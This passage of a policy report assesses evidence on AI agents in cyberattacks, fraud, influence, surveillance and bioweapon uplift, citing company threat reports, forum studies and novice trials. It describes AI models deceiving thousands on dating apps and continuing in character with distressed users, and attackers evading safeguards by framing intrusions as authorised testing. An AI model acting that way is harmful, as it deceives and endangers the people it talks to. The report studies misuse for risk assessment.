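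The opposite mistake is to count all the harm from attacks that involved AI as harm caused by AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a comment that cyber-attacks using AI already cause far more than $20 billion of damage a year. Even if correct, that figure is the total loss from those attacks. The marginal risk is much smaller if most of the attackers would have succeeded without AI, as the swindler did when he wrote his own messages.

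#### Experts and models

Experts can estimate quantities that nobody can measure, such as how many new criminals a future model would attract. Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts agreed much more closely on the chance that an attack would succeed than on the number of attackers or the size of the losses. One expert apparently ignored the starting value and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same figure for every level of AI ability.

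Nine people is a small sample, and they disagreed most about the terms that have no upper limit. Still, writing the estimates down shows where they disagree. Two experts who both call a model "dangerous" may discover that one expects more criminals and the other expects bigger losses, and different evidence would settle each point.

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated AI's effect only for the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the team used an AI model to simulate five experts. In the one case where both kinds of estimate were available, the AI's probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', but its estimates of quantities were sometimes up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, such differences can change the estimated total risk by more than a factor of ten.

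In the models, the AI available in autumn 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. No single term explained the increase in all seven. The number of attempts per actor, which doubled in the invented example, was never the main driver, partly because more attacks bring a greater risk of arrest. Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The AI estimators suggested that unreliable tools could hinder a skilled attacker. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, so part of the fall may be an artifact.

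These figures are less useful to a government because the risk models assume that attackers have full use of the AI despite any safeguards, and they leave out defenders' reactions. The figures also go out of date quickly. One of the two measures of AI ability behind them was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises of which the best AI models of autumn 2025 solved roughly 55 to 60%. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench because AI models were solving about 93% of the exercises, which left little room to tell the models apart. The team behind the risk models advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The risk models are better for comparing scenarios and finding which missing fact would change the answer most.

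#### What never gets published

Selective reporting affects every row of the evidence table. A security company has a reason to publicise the most alarming attack it has seen, and a developer may prefer to publish the test its model passed. Even a careful outside investigation can have gaps, as METR's account of the Hugging Face attack did. The published results can all be true and still be misleading together if dull or embarrassing results were left out.

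A partial remedy in medicine and economics is to make researchers register their plans before they know the results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes the same for AI tests. Developers would describe the attacker and the test in advance, and an independent body would record the results in a public register, leaving out hazardous details. A developer could still choose to test against a weak attacker, but everyone could see that it had.

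### A checklist for claims that an agent is dangerous

1. Who would cause the harm, and how many such people are there? For an accident, who would give the agent the necessary access?
2. Which stage does the agent make easier, and is that where attackers fail now?
3. Is the comparison with no AI, or with the tools people already have?
4. Does the evidence come from an agent alone, people using it, real victims, or someone's estimate?
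5. Did anyone defend the target, and did the testers work as hard as a real attacker would?
6. Could the model have recognised the test?
7. Which term of the formula changes, by how much, and how wide is the range?
8. Does the estimate include what defenders can do with the same agent?
9. Is the loss a steady cost or a small chance of catastrophe?
10. Who published the result, and would they have published the opposite one?

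## What criminals and states have done with agents so far

Most public evidence about criminal and state use of agents comes from the companies that run the models. They can see what a suspect asked for and what the software did, but they often can't follow the operation once it leaves their service, and they choose which cases to publish. Researchers who read criminals' forums have found much less change than the companies' reports suggest.

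### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent looked for vulnerable systems, worked inside the victims' networks, sorted the stolen files, and used the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand. The criminal supplied the goal and a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing.

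The criminal demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid, so the known damage is the theft of medical, financial and government records. Anthropic concludes that one person with an agent can have the impact of a whole criminal team, which is plausible for the number of victims but unproven for the money extorted.

In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign against about 30 targets. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff, reports that the campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The human attackers chose the targets and built software around Claude Code that let it carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and decide along the way what to collect.

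Critics doubt that this automation achieved as much as Anthropic suggests. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) cite a rebuttal based on the agent's high failure rate, and they stress that the agent was coordinating widely available open-source tools rather than inventing anything. Both objections are reasonable, but the campaign still showed that software could do much of the work of an intrusion, using methods that defenders already knew. An agent can also tolerate more failures than a human team because it can try again with little effort, at least until the failures alert the victim.

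### Break-ins since December 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes cases involving biological research and conventional weapons, as well as the types described below. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Only one case, which involved copying a model's abilities, involved Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. The rest involved weaker models.

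These are the main computer intrusions:

| Actor | Targets | Agents' share | People's share | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian spies, whom public reporting links to the group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including governments and drone makers | Running deceptive email campaigns, rebuilding tools that security products had detected, sorting stolen data | Choosing targets, refining the agents' instructions | Mail from at least eight organisations, a drone vision system's software kit, over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
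| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Technology providers and their customers, an airline, an energy company | Nearly all the work in a theft from one software provider and about 200 of its customers | Setting general goals, demanding payment | Over a terabyte of data from another provider, including millions of payment card records |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searching for software flaws around the clock, scouting foreign government networks | Building the system, taking part in intrusions | Student data from an education company, citizens' names and addresses from a Southeast Asian agency |
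| A Russian-speaking criminal operation | Hotel booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Testing many targets in parallel | Setting the scope for each target | 26 gigabytes from one victim, for which it sought $1.5 to $2.5 million |
| A lone French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, among them European political parties, media and think tanks | Scouting, reviewing code, helping to build a searchable database of stolen personal data | Choosing targets, publishing the results | Access to at least 14 organisations, about 140,000 records that included political opinions |

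People kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to profit. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Agents mainly increased the amount of work one person could do. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

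It is harder to say how much of the damage would have happened anyway. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and Anthropic acknowledges that criminals searched the internet for weakly protected systems long before AI. The activist is a better example of marginal risk, since a campaign against 42 organisations would be a lot of work for one person without an agent. Anthropic says such campaigns needed many skilled operators as recently as a year earlier. This is an experienced team's judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody has a similar activist working without AI to compare with.

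Some of the damage is also known only from the attackers' accounts. The people who broke into the energy company said they could control electric car charging in customers' homes, but Anthropic reports this only as a claim.

Several groups stole access to AI as well as data. They took API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. A thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks that are billed to the customer and look like the customer's activity. The activist ran the entire month-long campaign on stolen keys. The Russian-speaking operation attacked AI companies partly to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but never got it. Key theft makes customer vetting less effective against misuse, because a thief can use the account of a customer who has passed.

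### Fraud

A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to run most of the profiles on them. The studio presented the apps as fully human, but during two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The targets were in the US and had to buy credits to keep messaging after they used up their allowance. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Paid workers ran about a quarter of the profiles and handled the video calls and social media contacts that made the apps look genuine.

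Each persona was closer to a chatbot than an agent, since it mostly wrote messages and followed a fixed series of conversational stages. The studio could have hired people to write the messages, as romance scammers have long done, so the personas added harm only through conversations it could not have afforded to staff. Anthropic gives no figure for the financial losses, and there were other harms. Some users wrote about serious illness or acute distress, and the replies stayed in character even in the few sampled cases where the model had identified the harm in its reasoning.

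In its 2025 report, Anthropic described another type of fraud, in which North Koreans used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, with the wages intended for the country's weapons programmes. The workers provided false identities and relied on Claude for much of the work, apparently unable to perform basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without it. This is the clearest case in these reports of AI supplying a skill that people lacked, although the skill was ordinary programming, not hacking.

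OpenAI's reports describe more modest changes. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to make its existing routine more efficient rather than build a new one around AI. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers romance scams, other frauds and covert influence operations. OpenAI's summary, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), reports that offenders typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different stages. The dating apps also used models from other developers to suggest replies to the paid workers and edit profile pictures. One company may therefore see only part of an operation.

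### Influence

Anthropic describes nine covert attempts to influence public opinion. It rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material confined to a single community on one platform, to 6. One operation scored 1, three scored 2, three scored 3, and one scored 4. Anthropic did not rate the ninth, in which individuals used Claude to produce material for Russian state media.

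The highest score went to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking coordinator supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into radio scripts, social media posts and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude refused to name real people as militants, because doing so could have sent the security forces after them. Radio Lengo Songo, a station that investigators say the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded, broadcast the material every day.

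A French advertising agency had far less success. It used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most attracted little visible interest from real people. Unlike the radio station, which already had listeners, the sites had to find an audience. AI makes propaganda cheap to produce, but these cases suggest that production was not the main obstacle. Anthropic also stopped some operations before they had time to build an audience.

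An operation with a low rating can still harm people. A network linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK scored only two. It had an agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. The network also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. These profiles could endanger people even if nobody reads the network's propaganda.

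### Surveillance

In Mali, a single consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The consultant decided what the platform should do, and Claude did most of the engineering. One component writes an intelligence file on any phone number, and the consultant had its warrant requirement removed.

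Anthropic could ban the consultant but could not switch off the finished platform, which runs on local computers with a local AI model. Anthropic documents no arrests that resulted from the system, but it cites Human Rights Watch and the US State Department, which have recorded Mali's security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

In other cases, one person did work that used to need a team. One user in China produced files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures, including possible ways to pressure them. Another, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit people in Syria as informants on Uyghur military units, writing to them in the local dialect. A third, linked to a Chinese police academy, obtained guidance naming ten private citizens to put under "control" after Claude refused an earlier request.

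In Iran, an organisation with offices across the provinces claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 people in a year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

Most of these governments already watched the same communities before they used AI. AI removed some of the practical limits on this surveillance, such as the shortage of analysts, engineers and interpreters. As a result, governments may now watch dissidents who were once too obscure to be worth an analyst's time.

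### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their analysis gives a broader view than individual striking cases, which cannot show how common a type of misuse is. They selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample does not represent all banned users, let alone all criminals.

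Most of the activity was preparation. Sixty-nine per cent of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this rise. Because the score adds its components together, someone who built working malware but had no known victim could still score highly. The rise therefore shows that Anthropic caught more people doing worrying things, but it doesn't show that more people suffered harm.

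There are some signs of a real change. Automated data theft became 6.2% more common in the second half while tool development fell by 12%, which suggests that more users had already got into a network. But these are small shifts in a selected group. The number of techniques a user tries can also be a misleading measure of danger. The espionage campaign of November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users had tried. It was dangerous because the agent could string the techniques together.

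Google has also described a growing threat, though its emphasis has shifted between reports. The November 2025 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers used AI-enabled malware and no longer sought only productivity gains. The February 2026 issue again emphasised productivity gains. The May 2026 issue described a move to "industrial-scale" use, which is hard to test without a count.

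In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* said the company had for the first time identified an attacker with an exploit, which it believes AI helped develop, for a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this. Google's evidence is a useful check on Anthropic's because some of it comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which investigates break-ins from the victims' side.

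### What criminals tell one another

Hughes and colleagues studied what criminals write to one another by searching an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for words related to AI. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between 1 November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025.

A program sorted the threads by topic. Two researchers then analysed 3,203 of them closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had flagged as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The total of 97,895 threads overstates the debate among criminals, because the search terms included ordinary words like "model" and "prompt". The language model classed 97.3% of the threads as "other".

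The researchers compared what they read with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name taken from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, agents do the work of a criminal gang, so one person can buy the whole operation as a package. The milder future, "Vibercrime", is named after "vibe coding", or describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. In it, AI assistants make existing criminals somewhat more productive and help some newcomers get started, but criminal businesses work much as before.

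The evidence through the end of 2025 barely matched the milder scenario. Low-skilled criminals could already buy or copy ready-made programs, so they had little need for AI to write new ones. Skilled users used AI to save time on routine programming, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Chatbots sold specifically for crime attracted a lot of curiosity but few reports of success. People who claimed to have developed one admitted it was just an unrestricted chatbot. Researchers also found no market for agents that would run a criminal business's servers or collect its money.

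AI did catch on in some areas that were already heavily automated, such as junk websites that earn advertising revenue, social media bots and certain romance scams. One seller charged a dollar for a fake nude picture of a real person. Even there, the work took a lot of human effort. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing potential victims to chatbots.

Safeguards seem to have helped. From late 2024, forum users increasingly complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and inconvenience to make large-scale abuse harder, but do not stop determined attackers. Their main advice to governments and industry is not to panic.

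### Why the sources disagree

The two sets of evidence cover mostly different periods. The forum data end only weeks after OpenClaw appeared, in the same month that the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report begin. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of criminals using AI to discover new software flaws. By September 2026, both Google and Anthropic had reported attackers using AI for this kind of work, so that finding is now out of date. Their finding about novices may still hold, since ready-made criminal tools still exist.

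But the sources also disagree about 2025, when the periods they cover overlap. Anthropic looks for the most serious misuse it can find, while Hughes and colleagues looked for what was typical. Suppose 1,000 criminals each attack one victim a month, and ten of them then use agents to attack 17 a month each. The monthly number of victims rises by 16%, to 1,160, but 99% of the criminals have gained nothing. A forum study would correctly find little change, even though a company that caught two of the ten would have good reason to be alarmed.

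Each source also misses some activity. A company knows only about the misuse it detects on its own models, and a clever user may look like an ordinary programmer. Forums show only what people choose to discuss, and a criminal with a profitable method has reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues argue that a real advance would still have produced guides or tools for sale, as earlier ones did. The argument is good for ordinary forum users but weak for closed groups, which would not sell their methods on forums. A disciplined intelligence service with its own models might appear in neither source.

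Security companies' incentive to publicise alarming attacks matters here too, and Hughes and colleagues add that AI companies generally do not publish their underlying data. Anthropic's reports do include unflattering facts, such as failed safeguards, and outsiders support some of the cases. Microsoft separately described one of the Russian spies' operations, and investigators of the Wagner group gave Anthropic the tip that led it to the radio operation. Claims about how much of the work the agents did have the least outside support, because only Anthropic has the logs.

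The forum study is more convincing about novices. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", but its own examples often involve people with some expertise. One of the Chinese undergraduates had been an intern at a security company. These cases are good evidence that agents help capable people do more, but weaker evidence that agents turn beginners into expert hackers.

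### Which harms are established, growing or unobserved

The evidence firmly establishes that people have used agents to steal data from many organisations at once and to extort some of them. It also shows that governments have used AI to build and run surveillance, and that fraudsters have used it to deceive tens of thousands of people. AI has also been used for covert propaganda, but the effect on opinion has not been established. In all of these cases, it is still unknown how much of the damage AI added.

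Attackers' use of agents inside victims' networks is probably growing, since Guru and colleagues' figures and the 2026 cases both suggest an increase. Their search for unknown software flaws is probably growing too, though there are still few public cases. Several unrelated operations have involved the theft of AI access, which suggests that there is a market for it.

None of the intrusions described here caused a long power or water outage, and people chose the targets in all of them. No one has documented the packaged criminal gang of the "Stand-Alone Complex" being sold to ordinary criminals. The five biological cases in Anthropic's report involved working scientists, and the company does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The absence of worse cases is weak evidence about models as capable as Mythos, which hardly appear in the record because access to them was limited or heavily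 safeguarded.

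## Whether agents put mass-casualty attacks within reach of small groups

Theft, fraud and surveillance happen largely on computers, where an agent can do much of the work itself. Killing large numbers of people with a pathogen or a chemical also takes physical work, which an agent cannot do without a person or a robot. The hardest disagreement about severity is over whether an agent's help would enable a small group to carry out such an attack when it otherwise could not.

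### Why information is not enough

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) divides the development of a weapon of mass destruction into five stages: research, acquiring materials and equipment, production, turning the product into a usable weapon, and delivery. A group must complete all five, and information is never all it needs. It also needs someone to sell it the materials, as well as premises, equipment and people who can do the practical work, and it has to stay organised and undetected throughout. Part of the practical skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and find hard to put into words.

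In a survey for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, funded by a US defence agency, Bajema and Zarka asked specialists what AI might change over the next five to ten years. Each question on biological weapons was answered by 29 to 53 people, and each one on chemical weapons by 17 to 34. The specialists broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps people with expertise and resources more than it helps novices. In biology, Bajema and Zarka see the biggest gain for state programmes and for scientists who know their field but not how to make a weapon.

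AI agents would probably help attackers only a little with chemical weapons. Well-known methods already work, so attackers have little reason to look for new ones. Large quantities of ingredients are still hard to get and dangerous to handle. A chemical also doesn't multiply after release as a pathogen can, so a group that wants many victims has to produce and spread a lot of it.

Bajema and Zarka criticise other researchers for neglecting groups' intent. Few groups interested in unconventional weapons have ever tried to make them, and conventional weapons are usually easier to get and control.

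The survey is good at identifying which obstacles exist but less reliable on how long they will last. Most respondents came from the US and allied countries, and they gave their opinions before any of the 2026 models existed. Bajema and Zarka think the situation could change quickly if AI gains control of capable robots, or if general models come to match human knowledge in every field.

### Which obstacles AI may be wearing down

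In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue that people rely too much on a lack of skill to prevent attacks. They say the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different abilities. A beginner can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic techniques. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

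That figure also supports the other side. If so many people already have the basic skills and almost none of them attack anyone, something else must be preventing attacks, and the obvious candidate is lack of desire. AI could still add to the danger by giving more people the skills. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass death and would persist for months. Among 500,000 people with the necessary skills, we would expect 0.5 such people. If AI raised the number with the skills to five million, we would expect five. These numbers are invented, and all five people would still need materials and a place to work.

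Agents may reduce the need for skill faster than chatbots did, because they can carry out a step instead of explaining it to a novice who may misunderstand. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested eight leading models on practical molecular biology tasks for agents, and the agents matched or beat human experts overall. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes three experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly completed a procedure using instructions written by an OpenAI model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents can increasingly do some biological design work by themselves and let experts test far more designs than before.

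There is fairly good evidence that AI is reducing the need for skill, but much less that it is reducing the need for materials, equipment or organisation. A robot, for example, still needs supplies and somebody to own and load it.

### What happened when novices tried

By early 2025, AI models were doing very well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. RAND's red-team study of January 2024 found that AI made no significant difference to attack plans, but the models it tested were so much weaker that the result is now only of historical interest. Two larger trials have since tested what novices can do with AI, one in a laboratory and one on computers.

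*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that resembled parts of producing a virus. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or solved design problems on a computer, with no laboratory work.

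| | Laboratory trial | Computer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Finishing all three core tasks | Accuracy |
| With AI and the internet | 5.2% (4 of 77 people) | About 17% |
| With the internet only | 6.6% (5 of 76 people) | About 5% |
| Estimated ratio (95% range) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

The ratio for the computer trial comes from a statistical model, so it differs from simple division. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about that trial, points out that 17% is still a low score. But the questions were hard for everyone, and novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

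In the laboratory, AI made no clear difference to whether participants finished, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people who used AI most did no better on the one task where the team could check this.

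The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but the models may still have doubled a novice's small chance of success.

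Participants in the trial also had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain any materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. A real group would lack these advantages and would probably do worse, with or without AI.

Smaller trials have been inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory pilots from 2025. The first, with eight participants, found no evidence that AI helped. The second, with ten, found a trend in AI's favour but was too small to confirm it. In a separate Anthropic trial, Claude Opus 4 improved performance 2.53-fold, compared with 1.70-fold for the less capable Sonnet 4.

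#### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

A better chatbot might help novices in the laboratory if they failed because the AI misled them, but it might not help much if they lacked hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines participants' notebooks and AI conversations from the laboratory trial to investigate why they failed. It focuses on a task in which participants had to make some choices on paper before doing the practical work.

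In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 people began the practical work with choices that could have succeeded, which raises the rate to 41%. Wrong advice from the models was therefore part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

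The 41% may overstate how well the average novice would do, since people who chose well on paper may also have been more careful in the lab. But the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, because bad advice is a problem developers are fixing. Other evidence also suggests that the models have improved since then. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many biology tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks.

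### What Anthropic found among its users

The five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes. None involves a terrorist group. The scientists' work could have been used for either medicine or weapons. They accessed Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, some through resellers that hid where the requests came from.

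In one case, Claude's safeguards blocked the sensitive requests, and the service the scientists were using later sent such requests to other companies' models. In another, the safeguards limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In a third, a newer Claude model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The safeguards did little to hinder two projects on toxins because Anthropic had designed its filter mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions of concern and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

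Anthropic says the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats". Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report before publication, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published evidence does not establish that the scientists were weapons developers, since Anthropic says it does not know what they intended.

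More important for small groups, Anthropic also says in the report that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. This doesn't establish that the current models are dangerous, but it means that reassuring results from older models can't be assumed to apply to them.

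### Attacks on essential services

An attack on electricity, water or healthcare needs no laboratory, and an agent can do more of the work because the break-in happens on a computer. But a break-in alone rarely kills anyone. The intruder also has to reach the systems that control physical equipment, understand how that particular site works, and keep it disabled for longer than the staff can cope without it. Engineers may be able to run some of the equipment by hand while the control systems are down.

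There is little evidence on these later stages. The nearest case in Anthropic's report is the intruders' claim that they could control car chargers in people's homes. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for AISI in which 157 participants attempted computer security exercises, half of them with access to AI. The exercises covered networks, operating systems and software flaws, so even a large benefit from AI would not show that a novice could cause a long blackout.

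Agents could make the worst outcomes more likely by attacking many sites at once, since repair crews and spare parts are limited. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and warns that AI may increase all three together. If each rose by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high. A small group with an agent is probably closer to disrupting an essential service than to making a pathogen, but most such disruptions would fall far short of mass casualties.

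### Very small chances of very large losses

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. They defined a major outbreak as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and they counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median estimate was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after 65 of the 77 participants learned the results of the laboratory trial and answered again.

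A 0.3% chance of 100,000 deaths amounts to 300 expected deaths in a year, but the forecasters disagreed widely about the chance. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less, or at most five expected deaths, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, or at least 1,000. Expertise did not guarantee accuracy. The median virologist predicted that 40% of the novices with AI would finish the core laboratory tasks, compared with 16% for the practised forecasters and a true figure of 5.2%.

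When the possible loss is this large, even a small increase in an attacker's chances can matter. Suppose ten groups attempt an attack each year, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 1% a year. If AI doubled both the number of groups and each group's chance, that would rise to about 4%, even though nearly every group would still fail.

It is often reasonable to wait until a trial detects an effect before acting on an ordinary harm, but for a possible catastrophe, the top of the estimated range deserves as much attention as the middle. The laboratory trial found no significant effect, yet it could not exclude a 2.6-fold increase in success. FAS suggests asking whether evidence is likely to arrive while there is still time to change course. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, its results appeared the following February, and an explanation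 for many of the failures came only in November 2026. Developers released several generations of models in the meantime.

Taken alone, however, this reasoning would justify almost any restriction. It would support closing university biology courses, which teach more laboratory skill than any chatbot does. Few people would accept that, because the harm to medicine would be enormous and certain. A restriction on an AI model likewise has to do more good than harm, however large the attack it might prevent.

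### What would change each side's mind

A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would be the most useful evidence. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. If a repeat found 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak would be 0.7%. That result should also make people less confident that a lack of practical skill will stop novices. So should a trial in which AI helped trained scientists a lot in the laboratory, or a real plot in which investigators could show that an agent had supplied a skill the group lacked.

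There would be less reason to fear that AI will soon make such attacks possible if a much larger repeat of the 2025 trial found little or no benefit from the best models. The repeat would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. There would also be less reason for fear if people with excellent advice still failed to obtain materials or to combine the separate tasks into one project, which the 2025 trial did not test.

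Developers are still mostly running smaller studies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI company Reflection compared how well its own model and Kimi K3 helped novices plan a biological attack on paper. The comparison addresses marginal risk, but the trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

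For essential services, a comparable test would have novices use agents to attack a realistic copy of a plant's control systems while the plant's usual staff defended it. If the novices repeatedly caused outages that the staff could not end within days, the case for restricting such agents would be much stronger. If they broke in but the staff soon restored service, spending on backup equipment and repair crews would probably save more lives than restricting the agents.

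## How quickly advanced capabilities become downloadable, and what developers can do before release

Restricting a closed model delays attackers only until someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. For hacking, the best-measured dangerous skill, this delay has recently been about four to seven months. Much of the evidence comes from the UK's AISI, which has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023.

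### AISI's comparison of July 2026

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. For each, it looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

One test had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years of experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude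 Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones". An agent starts with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking.

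The overall lag of four to seven months combines the results of the two tests. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use:

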